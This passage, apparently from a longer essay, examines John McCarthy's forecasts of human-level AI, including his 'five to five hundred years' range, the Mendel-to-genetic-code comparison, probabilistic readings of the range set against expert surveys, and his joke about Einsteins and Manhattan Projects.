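| Programs that sort cases into fixed categories become economically important | 5 to 10 years |
| Industrial robots that use vision become economically important | 5 to 10 years |
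| Household servant robots | Doubtful before 50 years |
| Human-level AI | Between 5 and 500 years |

The programs in the second row make decisions such as whether to accept a credit card charge. Programmers already knew what mechanisms these programs needed, and McCarthy noted that a company was building one for American Express. He could estimate when they would become useful much as an engineer would. For human-level AI, he thought some of the mechanisms were still unknown, so he gave only the range.

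McCarthy's doubt that robot servants would arrive before 2037 is more revealing. Such a robot needs a good body, but only some of the intellectual abilities of humans. If somebody had written a human-level program in 1997, robot servants would probably have followed within forty years. So McCarthy must have had some doubt about early human-level AI as well.

If his doubt meant a 25% chance of robot servants by 2037, and human-level AI by 2027 would raise that chance to 80%, then his probability for human-level AI by 2027 could be at most 0.25 / 0.8, or about 31%. He gave no such figures, and different ones would give a different limit. But his doubt would have to be very mild for him to consider human-level AI within forty years as likely as not.

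He also kept the range the same after an important discovery. In *AI: The Second Wave* he called the precise treatment of nonmonotonic reasoning the most important logical idea AI had contributed. Such reasoning lets a program conclude that a bird can fly, then withdraw the conclusion when it learns that the bird is a penguin. Researchers had developed this treatment since the 1970s, mostly after he wrote the notes.

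If human-level AI needs a fixed number of discoveries, each one should shorten the wait. McCarthy may have thought that this discovery had revealed as many new problems as it solved, or he may have been repeating a familiar phrase without reconsidering the estimate.

### From Mendel to the genetic code

Just after giving the range in 1987, McCarthy said that it had taken a hundred years to go from Mendel to the genetic code. He had been comparing AI with genetics since at least 1973, when he wrote that progress in the theory of AI was disappointingly slow but no worse than in genetics before DNA. In 1984 he told Johnson that AI was one of the difficult sciences, like genetics, and could conceivably take just as long.

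His figure of a hundred years is accurate. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on pea plants in 1866. He had found that parents pass on traits in separate units, so a trait can disappear in one generation and return in the next. James Watson and Francis Crick described the double helix of DNA in 1953. Between 1961 and 1966, Marshall Nirenberg and other scientists worked out the genetic code, the rules cells use to translate DNA sequences into proteins.

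The comparison supports McCarthy's view that one great idea may not be enough. Mendel knew nothing about DNA, and after its structure was known, biologists still had to work out the code. But this is only one case, and McCarthy chose it after he knew how it ended. If he had used turbulence again, the hundred years would have been a minimum. The example also doesn't support either end of his range, since a hundred years is far from both.

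Biologists took almost no notice of Mendel's paper until 1900, when botanists with similar results rediscovered it. Of the hundred years, 34 passed before the rediscovery, 53 between the rediscovery and the double helix, and 13 between the double helix and the full genetic code. If McCarthy meant the hundred years to measure how difficult genetics was, he should have left out most of the first 34, which would reduce the figure to about 66.

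A forecast in calendar years, however, should include the time an idea goes unread, because this delays a science as much as waiting for someone to have the idea. Ideas can easily go unread in a small field, and Johnson reported Minsky's estimate that fewer than a hundred people were doing theoretical work in AI in 1984.

McCarthy himself had trouble persuading other researchers to take up his ideas. In his recollection of the Dartmouth workshop, on Stanford University's website, he wrote that he invented alpha-beta pruning there in response to a chess program by Alex Bernstein of IBM. He recommended it to Bernstein, who was unconvinced. In the 1973 memo, he regretted that he had persuaded few others to work on AI theory in the way he had proposed in papers of 1959, 1963 and 1970.

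The neglect of Mendel also makes the low end of the range a little more plausible. In 1890 a biologist might have said that the study of heredity needed a stroke of genius, although Mendel's paper had been in libraries for 24 years. AI's missing idea might also have been in print already, in which case human-level AI was closer than it seemed.

The start of AI's hundred years is less clear. If the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 corresponds to Mendel's paper, the hundred years end in 2056. But Mendel had stated a problem about heredity clearly enough for others to work on it, while McCarthy wrote in 1987 that nobody had yet formulated some of AI's problems. On that view, AI did not yet have an equivalent of Mendel's paper, and the hundred years had not started.

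The end point is doubtful too, because the genetic code is a piece of knowledge and human-level AI is a working machine. Medicine made little use of the double helix for about 25 years after 1953. In the 1973 memo, McCarthy had compared the difficulty of AI to that of a much harder task: using the mechanisms of DNA to make an artificial animal with specified properties that would breed true. Biologists had known the full code for seven years by then and were nowhere near making such an animal. If human-level AI is that hard, a hundred years may well be too few.

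### The statements of 2004 to 2007

In the slides of March 2004, McCarthy asked when we would get human-level AI and answered, "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years." This differs slightly from his 1972 statement that it would take between five and five hundred years. The 1972 statement would be false if human-level AI took six hundred years, whereas the later one only mentions two possibilities. He still believed it would happen, and answered "Sure" to the question of whether we would ever reach human-level AI.

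McCarthy also rejected extrapolating from a trend. Kurzweil, as McCarthy understood him, held that AI performance doubles every two years. If so, a forecaster could measure how far machines fell short and count the doublings needed. A thousandfold shortfall would take about ten doublings, or twenty years. McCarthy denied that AI progress followed any such law. He thought the next thousandfold increase in computer speed would not be enough, and if the missing piece is an idea, counting doublings cannot predict when someone will have it.

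Two years later, in July 2006, five of the original participants attended a conference at Dartmouth marking fifty years since the workshop. Asked what AI would be like after another fifty years, McCarthy said human-level AI was likely but not assured by 2056. The published conference report paraphrases his answer, so his own wording may have been more guarded.

Others who had been at the workshop disagreed with McCarthy, some more optimistic and some less. Oliver Selfridge thought that computers would do more planning by 2056 but would not have reached human level. Trenchard More thought it very unlikely that machines would ever match human imagination, while Ray Solomonoff said that really smart machines were not far off.

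McCarthy's answer is consistent with the range, because 2056 was fifty years away, but it is much more informative. If "likely" means a better than even chance, he put more probability on the first fifty years than on the remaining 450 and anything beyond them. The year 2056 is a hundred years after the workshop, but this has no bearing on the Mendel comparison, because the anniversary determined the date.

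The remark also fits reasonably well with his doubt in 1987 that robot servants would arrive before 2037. Together they suggest that he expected human-level AI around the middle of the twenty-first century. But two brief remarks made nineteen years apart are weak evidence, and he may never have thought of them as one forecast.

Another of McCarthy's remarks from 2006, that "AI was harder than we thought", has become better known. Mitchell (2022) quotes it in lecture slides alongside confident early forecasts by Shannon, Simon and Minsky. In 1961, Shannon expected a laboratory to produce something close to the robots of science fiction within ten or fifteen years. McCarthy was already cautious about dates in 1969, when he and his colleagues declined to say how long human-level AI would take.

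McCarthy's recollection of the workshop, dated 30 October 2006, three months after the conference, does not mention 2056. He wrote that the breakthrough he had hoped for at Dartmouth had not happened and that he thought new ideas were still needed. There was still no "well accepted plausible plan" for reaching human-level AI.

McCarthy gave neither a range nor a probability in his answers for lay readers, which he revised in November 2007. He wrote that most AI researchers believed AI needed new fundamental ideas, and so nobody could predict when it would reach human level. He may have written this some time before the revision.

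If McCarthy meant that nobody could say anything about the timing, he contradicted his answer at Dartmouth. People can't describe a new idea before having it, but they can still judge whether one is likely to appear within fifty years. His argument from missing ideas therefore supports only the weaker claim that nobody could name the year.

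## What so wide a range commits a forecaster to

McCarthy's range of five to five hundred years was very likely to prove true, but it was so wide that it gave DARPA almost nothing to plan by. Similarly, a courier who promises to deliver a parcel between eight in the morning and eight in the evening will nearly always keep the promise, but the customer has to stay in all day.

People judge a range by whether the event falls inside it and by how narrow it is, but narrowing it makes it more likely to miss the event. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, define a prediction as something that constrains what people expect of the future. They point out that adding caveats makes a prediction more likely to be true but less constraining.

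Statisticians often combine the two standards in a single score, where lower is better:

score = (latest year − earliest year) + (2/α) × (years by which the event misses the range)

Here α is the chance the forecaster gives to the event falling outside the range. For a range that should contain the event nine times in ten, α is 0.1, and the penalty is 20 points for each year by which the event misses the range.

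Neither McCarthy nor I. J. Good, whose 1959 estimate ran from about 1972 to 1989, ever stated a value for α. If both men meant their ranges to contain the arrival date nine times in ten, McCarthy scores 495 for an arrival anywhere in his range. Good scores 17, plus 20 for every year the arrival falls after 1989, so he does worse than McCarthy if human-level AI arrives later than about 2013. An arrival in 2030 would give Good a score of 837.

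But McCarthy does well only in comparison with people who were confident and wrong. A forecast of "2000 to 2100" made in 1972 would score only 100 for the same arrival date, and would have been far more useful to a sponsor.

### What could have refuted him

The range runs from 1977 to 2472, counted from the end of 1972. A human-level program built before the end of 1977 would have refuted the forecast, but nobody built one. For the next 495 years, only a proof that human-level AI was impossible could refute it.

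In his slides of March 2004, McCarthy wrote "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years." If this is a range, it runs from 2009 to 2504. The arrival of human-level AI before March 2009 would have refuted this later forecast, but it had not arrived by that date either.

McCarthy's range did rule out some opinions of the time. In 1970, *Life* magazine attributed to Minsky a forecast of three to eight years, almost all of which fell before McCarthy's earliest date. At the other extreme, the philosopher J. R. Lucas had argued in 1961 that AI was impossible, because a formal system cannot recognize the truth of a certain sentence about itself.

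### Two readings of the range

McCarthy gave an earliest and a latest date but no probabilities, so the two calculations that follow are illustrations and rest on assumptions he never stated. Both assume that human-level AI will arrive within the range. T is the number of years from the end of 1972 until it arrives.

The simplest assumption spreads the probability evenly, so that every year from the fifth to the five hundredth is equally likely:

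P(T ≤ t) = (t − 5) / 495

The median, where the chance reaches one half, is then 252.5 years, or about 2225. The chance of arrival by the end of 2026, after 54 years, is 49 / 495, or about 10%.

The other assumption gives equal probability to equal ratios of time, so that 5 to 50 years is as likely as 50 to 500. This is a log-uniform distribution:

P(T ≤ t) = ln(t/5) / ln(100)

Now the median is 50 years, which falls at the end of 2022. The chance of arrival by the end of 2026 is ln(10.8) / ln(100), or about 52%.

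Readers can therefore derive medians two centuries apart from the same statement by McCarthy. Armstrong and Sotala faced this problem when they compared old forecasts, because they needed a single year for each. When a forecaster gave a range, Armstrong took its midpoint, rounded down. That rule would turn McCarthy's range into a forecast for 2224, later than almost every other date in their data.

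The log-uniform reading is probably closer to what McCarthy had in mind. If he had thought every year from 5 to 500 years out equally likely, he would have put the chance of success within twenty years at only 3%, and he would have had little reason to mention five years. He also said in 2006 that human-level AI was likely by 2056, but the same even spread, starting in 2006, would put the chance at about 9%.

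The difference would have mattered to an official at DARPA. The log-uniform reading gives a 24% chance of human-level AI by the end of 1987, which is high enough to justify some preparation. Spreading the probability evenly across the years gives a 2% chance.

### Giving the same answer for thirty years

McCarthy repeated the range in January 1987, in *AI: The Second Wave*, and again in 2004. Fourteen years had passed without human-level AI by the first date and thirty-one by the second, and a forecaster should take account of that.

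Someone waiting at a country bus stop with no timetable might expect to wait anything from five minutes to several hours. If no bus has come after an hour, she should suspect that buses are infrequent, and expect the remaining wait to be longer than the whole wait she expected when she arrived.

The same reasoning applies to the log-uniform forecaster of 1972. After s years without success, the possible waits run from s to 500 years, and ranges whose endpoints have the same ratio are still equally likely. The new median is therefore the square root of 500 × s, counted from 1972. In January 1987 s was 14, which gives 84 years, or about 2057. In early 2004 it was 31, which gives about 124 years, or 2097.

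| When | Median after allowing only for the time gone by | Median after restating "5 to 500 years" |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1972 | 2022 | 2022 |
| January 1987 | 2057 | 2037 |
| Early 2004 | 2097 | 2054 |

When McCarthy restated the range, he put the median closer than he could justify from the passing of time alone, by 20 years in 1987 and by 43 years in 2004.

McCarthy had a good reason to move the earliest date. In 1972 he had argued that human-level AI might follow a few years after a stroke of genius, so if it still hadn't come by 1987, the earliest date was a few years after that. Moving the latest date from 2472 to 2504 hardly matters. The difficulty is with the dates in between, because three decades without a breakthrough ought to have made the later ones more likely.

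A little progress in the field could have made up for the lost time. Without any new evidence, the log-uniform forecaster in 2004 would have put the chance of human-level AI by 2054 at about 35%. Restating the range raises this to 50%. To justify that increase, the forecaster would have needed evidence about twice as likely to appear if human-level AI is coming by 2054 as if it isn't. A few solid advances in the theory of common sense might have been enough.

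McCarthy thought the field had advanced, but he never connected an advance with the range. For the same two numbers to remain right in both 1987 and 2004, the progress would have had to offset the delay almost exactly each time.

A forecaster can also keep giving the same range even if there is no progress, as long as the breakthrough is equally likely every year. Suppose each year has a 1% chance of producing an idea that leads straight to human-level AI. The chance of success within five years is about 5%, and the chance of still waiting after five hundred is under 1%, so "five to five hundred years" describes the wait fairly well. The same range fits the remaining wait equally well in every later year, because a year without the breakthrough doesn't change the odds for the years after it.

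This only works if the forecaster already knows that the yearly chance is 1%. Somebody who gave equal weight in 1972 to yearly chances of 10%, 1% and 0.1% should have cut the weight on 10% from a third to about 2% by 2004, because thirty-one failures in a row would be very unlikely if the chance were that high. McCarthy never gave an estimate of this kind, and he had stressed that the main problems were still unidentified, so he could hardly have claimed to know the yearly chance.

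The simplest explanation is that McCarthy meant "5 to 500 years" to say that nobody knew. The Coefficient Giving review includes a 1978 article in which he reportedly gave the same range for domestic robots. It would be odd if careful estimates had come out the same for a robot that cleans a house and a program with all the intellectual abilities of humans. The numbers also varied in the retelling, with Minsky quoting the estimate as "four to 400 years" in a 1981 article. Minsky later praised the estimate as realism.

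The repeated phrase is therefore poor evidence of what McCarthy thought about any particular date. He seems to have used the range to avoid giving a date, and he did not recalculate it when people asked him again. But he was willing to say in 2006 that success within fifty years was likely, so the phrase doesn't show that he had no opinion.

### The things McCarthy was willing to date

McCarthy gave narrower ranges for some other technologies. In the 1987 draft he expected two of them to become economically important in five to ten years, by 1997 at the latest. One was "heuristic classification", in which a program uses a specialist's rules of thumb to sort cases into categories. The other was industrial robots that use vision. The longest wait in this range is twice the shortest, while in his range for human-level AI it is a hundred times the shortest.

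He was right about classification, although the forecast wasn't very daring, because programs built on specialists' rules were already saving money when he wrote. One at the Digital Equipment Corporation was saving an estimated $40 million a year by 1986, according to figures that Coefficient Giving quotes from a standard textbook. That program configured orders rather than sorting cases, but DuPont had 100 expert systems in use by about 1988 and was saving an estimated $10 million a year.

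McCarthy's own example was a program to decide whether to accept a credit card charge. By the mid-1990s, card companies were also screening payments for fraud with neural networks, which learn from past cases without needing a specialist to write the rules. He had chosen a good application, but not all of the successful programs worked the way he described.

The forecast about robots is harder to judge. By 1997 electronics factories relied on cameras to position components on circuit boards, but most robots on car assembly lines still repeated the same movements on parts that a fixture held in place. Whether robots with vision were "economically important" by then depends on how much money counts as important, and McCarthy didn't specify an amount.

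McCarthy was too optimistic in thinking that the personal adviser for combining errands would be feasible "shortly". Route planners could later put a list of stops in a sensible order, but a person still had to supply the list. Noticing that a trip to the dentist is also a chance to return a library book requires broad knowledge of the owner's life, which no program had for decades.

McCarthy also predicted that a system for commercial communication between different companies' computers would need a surprising amount of AI, especially nonmonotonic reasoning. Companies did connect their computers, but they mostly agreed beforehand on fixed formats for orders and invoices and on what each message could mean, so the programs needed to do little reasoning.

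The remaining forecast has about ten years to run. McCarthy doubted that household servant robots would arrive before 2037. Robot vacuum cleaners have been on sale since the early 2000s, but they do only one of a servant's jobs. The forecast would fail if a robot that could do general housework went on sale before 2037. Even then, McCarthy would have been less wrong than someone who had called it impossible, because he had only expressed doubt.

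His caution about servants had good support. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) compared the computer that guided the Apollo spacecraft to the Moon with one that could go to the tobacconist and back, and judged the trip to the tobacconist much harder. Engineers could write the Apollo computer's routines in advance because its surroundings followed simple equations, but on the way to a shop the stairs might be blocked or the front door locked.

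These forecasts are too few and too loosely worded to show how reliable McCarthy was. He did revise one of them, though. He had first given "five to 500 years" for domestic robots, but by 1987 he doubted they would arrive within fifty years. He kept the old range for human-level AI.

### What other researchers expected in 1972

Michie, who worked on machine intelligence at Edinburgh, agreed with McCarthy that there was no objective basis for predicting the field's progress. But he thought opinions were worth collecting, and he published the results of a 1972 poll of sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or close to the field. AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, notes in its summary *Michie Survey* that Michie explained little about the method and may not have run the poll himself.

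The table sets the answers, as Coefficient Giving reports them, beside the two readings of McCarthy's range.

| Time until human-level AI | Respondents in the poll | McCarthy's range, log-uniform | McCarthy's range, spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% | 30% | 3% |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% | 20% | 6% |
| More than 50 years | 42% | 50% | 91% |

The poll figures are shares of respondents (they add up to 101% because of rounding), while the others are one forecaster's probabilities. Still, an official who planned to believe a respondent picked at random would, before hearing the answer, have had expectations close to the log-uniform reading. McCarthy's range is a fair summary of how far his colleagues disagreed, though it looks absurdly wide as one man's estimate.

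The median answer was fifty years, or 2022, the same as the log-uniform median. The agreement is less exact than it looks because respondents apparently had only five options, as Grace (2015) notes in *Michie and overoptimism*. Someone who expected human-level AI in thirty-five years may have chosen fifty.

In January 2015, Grace wrote that almost three quarters of the answers had not yet proved wrong. If nobody had built human-level AI by 2022, when the fifty years ended, only the 42% who expected it to take longer could still be right.

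The poll also shows that not everyone in early AI expected quick success. Grace points out that the median wait of fifty years was longer than in almost all later surveys, where it was usually thirty to forty. A well-known collection of AI forecasts contains only eleven others from before 1980, and those are mostly public statements, which tend to be more optimistic than answers to a poll.

McCarthy was more hopeful than some later colleagues. AI Impacts lists a poll from the 2006 Dartmouth conference where he called human-level AI likely by 2056. The median answer was more than fifty years, or after 2056.

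### Arguments for a wide range

Armstrong and Sotala's study gives some support to forecasters who decline to be precise. The study used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a time for human-level AI. Experts often disagreed by fifty years or more. Forecasts that it was 16 to 25 years away were especially common, making up 21 of the 62 that Armstrong and Sotala treated as expert and 13 of the other 33. The 15 forecasts whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern. They concluded that experts had done no better than non-experts.

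That conclusion rested partly on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column in their spreadsheet. The column recorded how people had reached their forecasts, and the label "expert authority" did not mean that the forecaster was an expert. Good, Moravec and Ray Kurzweil each appeared on both sides of the comparison.

Armstrong then grouped the forecasts by type of forecaster. AI researchers predicted a wait of 10 to 25 years in 27% of their forecasts and more than 75 years in 23%. Researchers in artificial general intelligence (AGI), a newer name for roughly what McCarthy called human-level AI, were much more optimistic, with 54% of their forecasts between 10 and 25 years and only 8% beyond 75.

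In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) accepted the correction but still doubted that experts could forecast AI well, because they disagreed widely, many of their past forecasts had failed, and psychologists had found that people seldom become good at tasks of this kind. A researcher who predicts human-level AI in forty years may never find out whether the forecast was right, whereas a chess player learns within hours whether a plan was bad.

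Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish "grind", or steady work with known methods, from insight. Managers can often estimate how long a large project will take, even a creative one such as a video game, because they have practice with similar ones. Mathematicians rarely try to say when somebody will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, because the proof needs an idea that nobody has had. If AI also depends on insight, it is even harder to forecast, because mathematicians at least know exactly what they have to prove.

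This is very close to McCarthy's 1972 argument. It supports a wider range for human-level AI than for an ordinary engineering project, but not a factor of a hundred in particular. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) recommends greater uncertainty in every type of AI prediction, but a forecaster could follow that advice and still say which half of the range was more likely.

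Other groups have given more specific forecasts. The table's waits for later groups come from the years AI Impacts lists, and McCarthy's come from the log-uniform reading.

| Forecast | 10% chance within | 50% chance within | 90% chance within | Longest wait divided by shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCarthy, 1972 | 8 years | 50 years | 315 years | 40 |
| AGI-09 conference, 2009 | 11 years | 31 years | 66 years | 6 |
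| Winter Intelligence conference, 2011 | 17 years | 39 years | 139 years | 8 |
| Interviews by Alexander Kruel, counted from 2011 | 14 years | 24 years | 59 years | 4 |

The later groups may have known more than McCarthy, or they may have been overconfident. AI Impacts warns that several of the surveys probably attracted people who were unusually optimistic about human-level AI. People who agree with one another tend to produce a narrow range, whether or not they have good evidence for it.

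### Forecasts today

Forecasters still disagree by decades, partly because small changes in the question produce large changes in the answer. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance of something like human-level AI by 2047 when asked about machines doing tasks, and by 2116 when asked about occupations. A machine that can do every task in an occupation can presumably do the occupation, so most of the 69-year gap seems to come from how the researchers understood the questions.

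The wording of a survey question about probability can also make the answers hard to interpret. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts what share of the panel would choose each of several scenarios for AI progress.

Leaving the decision to a panel is one way to deal with McCarthy's problem that the goal is "not directly definable". It also means the experts are partly predicting one another's opinions. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, a forum post, argues that the survey's answers don't show how likely anyone thinks a scenario is.

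Someone who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose the slow scenario should give the same answer, 30%, as someone who is 99% sure. The institute nevertheless reported these answers as the probability of the scenario.

On both versions of the 2023 question, the researchers expected human-level AI sooner than a forecast based on McCarthy's old range would now put it. If it has not arrived by the end of 2026, the log-uniform forecaster of 1972 who has since learned only that time has passed would have a median of about 2137. That forecaster would give about a 15% chance of arrival by the end of 2047 and about 44% by the end of 2116, while the researchers gave 50% for each year. The researchers also had half a century of work on AI to draw on.

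## Einsteins and Manhattan Projects: the remark and its meaning

People often quote McCarthy's joke that human-level AI might require "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects". He gave no date for it in the joke.

### The versions and their source

Markoff (2009) quoted these words in the *New York Times* article *Optimism as Artificial Intelligence Pioneers Reunite*, when more than 200 of the Stanford laboratory's early scientists held a reunion. He reported that McCarthy wrote them in 1978 but did not say where.

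BBVA OpenMind's *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, a profile written after McCarthy's death, gives the same four numbers and the same year, also without a source. It says AI "needs" these things, where Markoff has "might require", and its last item is the funding of 0.3 Manhattan Projects. One of the profile's captions is still in Spanish, so the quotation may have been translated into Spanish and back. The writer could easily have taken it from Markoff's article, in which case the profile is not independent evidence for the date.

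Markoff later printed different numbers in his obituary of McCarthy, which has McCarthy asking for only 1.8 Einsteins and a tenth of what the Manhattan Project used (Markoff, 2011). This version omits Maxwell and Faraday and reduces the share of the Manhattan Project by two thirds. McCarthy may have told the joke more than once with whatever numbers came to mind, or somebody may have misremembered it.

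No first-hand source for the remark is known. It doesn't appear in the encyclopedia article that McCarthy was drafting in April 1978, though he discussed the prospects for human-level intelligence there. An early printing might appear in Pamela McCorduck's *Machines Who Think* (1979), in magazine profiles of the period (in *Science* or *Omni*, for example), or in Philip Hilts's *Scientific Temperaments* (1982), a book about three scientists, including McCarthy. According to Kirkus Reviews, Hilts wanted to show how each man's temperament shaped his thinking, and a joke like this would have suited that purpose.

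The best evidence that McCarthy counted missing ideas in Einsteins comes from his 1984 interview with Johnson. AI might be a problem that "will fall to brilliance", he said, "so that all we lack is one Einstein". But he was describing one possibility, and he thought a long, slow progression more likely.

### Three kinds of physicist

Albert Einstein changed the concepts that physicists worked with. Before 1905 they assumed that two events simultaneous for one observer were simultaneous for everyone. Einstein gave up that assumption, which resolved some persistent puzzles about light and motion. An Einstein of AI would presumably show that researchers had been posing the problem in the wrong terms.

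James Clerk Maxwell mostly started from effects that others had discovered. In the 1860s he united electricity and magnetism in one mathematical theory, which implied that waves could travel through space at about the speed of light. He concluded that light was such a wave. A Maxwell of AI might take methods that worked separately and show that they followed from one set of principles.

Michael Faraday knew little mathematics and made his discoveries by experiment. In 1831 he found that moving a magnet through a coil of wire produces an electric current. The equivalent in AI would be someone who builds and runs programs and discovers that they can do something no theory had predicted.

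Faraday, Maxwell and Einstein all worked on electromagnetism. Maxwell built his theory on Faraday's experiments, and Einstein opened his 1905 paper with the case of a magnet moving near a conductor, which Faraday had tried 74 years earlier. If McCarthy chose the names for this reason, he was thinking of a science that needs several kinds of discovery, each depending on the last. In 1972 he had already written that AI might need many successive discoveries.

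He may also just have picked three famous names. It would be rash to read much into the proportions, such as a theorist asking for more Faradays than Einsteins and Maxwells together, because the version in the obituary has no Faradays.

### What the Manhattan Project cost

The Manhattan Project was the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. When it began in 1942, physicists had known about nuclear fission for less than four years, but they understood it well enough to expect that a bomb could work. The remaining work was mainly to produce enough uranium and plutonium and make a weapon from them. Einstein didn't work on the project, and his equation relating mass and energy helps to explain the explosion but not how to cause it.

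The Manhattan Project itself needed some new ideas as well as engineering. The philosopher Ord (2022) lists scientific and engineering breakthroughs among the requirements for the bomb, along with political support, scarce materials and a vast amount of mundane work. Designing the implosion bomb, which squeezes plutonium with explosives, took a good deal of original physics. But Los Alamos, where the scientists designed the weapons, accounted for only about 4% of the project's cost. Most of the rest went to the plants that made the uranium and plutonium.

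The project cost about $2 billion, five times the original estimate, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*. American consumer prices have risen roughly eighteenfold since 1945, so that is about $36 billion today. The table also converts the cost to 1978 prices and to an equal share of the economy, based on $2 billion being a little under 1% of US output in 1945. The conversions are approximate.

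| Measure | Whole project | 0.3 of it | 0.1 of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars at the time | $2 billion | $600 million | $200 million |
| 1978 prices | $7.2 billion | $2.2 billion | $0.7 billion |
| 2026 prices | $36 billion | $11 billion | $3.6 billion |
| Same share of US output in 2026 | $270 billion | $80 billion | $27 billion |

The $2.2 billion McCarthy was asking for in 1978 was well over a hundred times the $9.2 million ARPA had given the Stanford project in its first ten years, even after adjusting for inflation.

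The Manhattan Project directly employed more than 125,000 people at its peak, according to the Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*, and three tenths of that is about 37,500. By comparison, Marvin Minsky estimated in 1984 that fewer than a hundred people were doing theoretical work in AI.

### The claim behind the joke

McCarthy's main point was that human-level AI lacked ideas more than money. The United States had already spent more than three times the sum he named on the atomic bomb, and even more on the B-29 bomber. The B-29 cost about $3 billion at the time to develop and build, so 0.3 Manhattan Projects was about a fifth of that. A government that wanted human-level AI badly enough could find that much money, but it could not buy five Faradays because nobody knows how to produce one.

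McCarthy's remark does not strictly rule out replacing ideas with money. Someone could accept his list of ingredients and still believe that ten Manhattan Projects would be enough without any Einsteins. His other statements suggest that he would have disagreed. In 2004 he denied that a thousandfold increase in computer speed would be enough. Johnson reported that McCarthy thought describing common sense was subtler than compiling millions of if-then rules, which was more or less what Edward Feigenbaum had suggested doing.

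A sponsor can get millions of rules by paying people to interview doctors, geologists and shopkeepers, and can hire more interviewers if the work goes too slowly. McCarthy hoped for a system with perhaps no more than 100,000 rules, from which a program could work out what to do in situations that nobody had described to it. Hiring more interviewers wouldn't produce such a system if no one knew what form the rules should take.

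But money can help produce ideas. Researchers need salaries and computers, and McCarthy acknowledged in 1972 that AI got proper research machines only when ARPA paid for them. A larger budget could also train more students, one of whom might be the missing Einstein. Faraday was a bookbinder's apprentice before the Royal Institution hired him, and he might have stayed in that trade if it had not had a post to offer.

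Money can also draw people away from the work that produces ideas. The companies that had come to recruit were one of the main worries at the 1984 meeting where Johnson wrote about McCarthy. Daniel Bobrow, who edited the field's leading journal, said that only 25 to 30 students a year earned doctorates specializing in AI, and that Bell Labs or IBM would gladly hire all of them. "Some people claim that we're eating our own seed corn," he told Johnson. Roger Schank of Yale, who had founded an AI company himself, complained that people no longer wanted to do science.

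This supports McCarthy's view that ideas were the scarce input, but it makes his recipe harder to carry out. If funding comes before the ideas, it may pay the people who could have had them to work on something else.

### Why the decimals are there

Nobody can hire seven tenths of an Einstein, so by giving a figure to one decimal place, McCarthy made it obvious that he had not calculated it and could not supply the estimate people wanted. A rounder phrase, such as "a couple of Einsteins", would have sounded more like a sincere guess.

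The joke's nonsensical figures have more point coming from McCarthy, because he cared a great deal about numbers. Markoff wrote that one of McCarthy's daughters gave him a license plate with one of his favourite sayings, "Do the arithmetic or be doomed to talk nonsense."

Even the Manhattan Project figure, the only one with a price, could not be accurate to a tenth. The real project cost five times its estimate, even though much of the physics was already known. The same overrun would turn 0.3 Manhattan Projects into 1.5. The uncertainty is obvious in the range of five to five hundred years, but a reader who misses the joke could mistake 0.3 for a real cost estimate.

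### Whether McCarthy gave up in 1978

A BBVA OpenMind profile presents the remark as a surrender. According to the profile, McCarthy was near the end of his research career in 1978 and had to abandon his purist idea of AI, and he "resignedly recognized" this in the joke.

The timing is wrong. McCarthy was 50 in 1978, and he did not step down from his Stanford chair until 1994, according to Stanford Engineering. He was also starting some of his most important work. Wikipedia's *John McCarthy (computer scientist)* dates his development of circumscription, a method of nonmonotonic reasoning, to 1978–1986. Circumscription lets a program assume that the exceptions it can infer from its facts are the only ones. By July 1978 McCarthy was offering to lecture on a new formal way of reasoning by conjecture.

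McCarthy had not lowered his goal either. In the encyclopedia draft of that April, he wrote that the ultimate goal was to understand intelligence well enough to make computers more intelligent than people. He admitted that the field was far from it, but he did not sound resigned. His rough notes at the end of the file include the line "Plenty for the ambitious lad to do".

McCarthy kept working towards human-level AI for decades. In 1984 he told Johnson that AI should produce programs that could do anything intellectual that humans can. In 1987, in *AI: The Second Wave*, he listed nonmonotonic reasoning and a logical treatment of contexts as his current work. He was still asking what stood in the way of human-level AI in his lectures of the 2000s.

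Markoff tells a milder version of the same story in the obituary. He wrote that the Stanford laboratory set out in 1964 to create a working AI system within a decade, and that years later McCarthy "developed a healthy respect for the challenge". This is a second, though late, report of the ten-year target, and Markoff, like Moravec, calls it a goal. But McCarthy had already shown respect for the challenge in his Mars memo of June 1964.

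McCarthy had already written in 1972 that AI needed at least one stroke of genius. His 1978 joke about needing Einsteins put numbers on that opinion.

### Three tenths of a Manhattan Project today

Funding on the scale McCarthy asked for is now available. His 0.3 Manhattan Projects comes to about $11 billion at today's prices, or about $80 billion when measured as a share of the economy. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres and other equipment, much of it for AI, which is several times the larger figure.

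Some of this money would not have counted towards McCarthy's total. The four companies use their data centres to answer customers' questions and run other firms' software as well as to develop new systems, while the Manhattan Project had one purpose and no customers. They also compete, so several of them may pay separately to learn the same thing. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* describes a "Manhattan Project for AI" as a project that the US government would start and that would pool private companies' computing resources, so the four companies' separate efforts don't qualify.

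Still, the gap is so wide that these objections hardly affect the result. Even if only a tenth of the money went on developing more capable AI, a little over $100 billion of spending would cover the $11 billion. If AI still lacks anything on McCarthy's list, it must therefore be the scientific insight that the physicists stand for.

The spending figures can't show whether he was right to put the physicists on the list. Companies might reach human-level AI by spending far more than 0.3 Manhattan Projects on existing methods, in which case money would have replaced the missing ideas. They might also reach it with the same total spending because an employee has an idea as important as Maxwell's.

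## The ideas McCarthy thought were missing, and the test of later AI

In his slides of March 2004, McCarthy offered his own ideas for reaching human-level AI but added that "most likely they are not enough". He was more definite about what machines still could not do, and illustrated each gap with a small problem. He thought neural networks would have the same gaps as programs that reason by logic. In an abstract for a lecture at the University of Toronto, he wrote that the problems also arise in biological approaches to AI.

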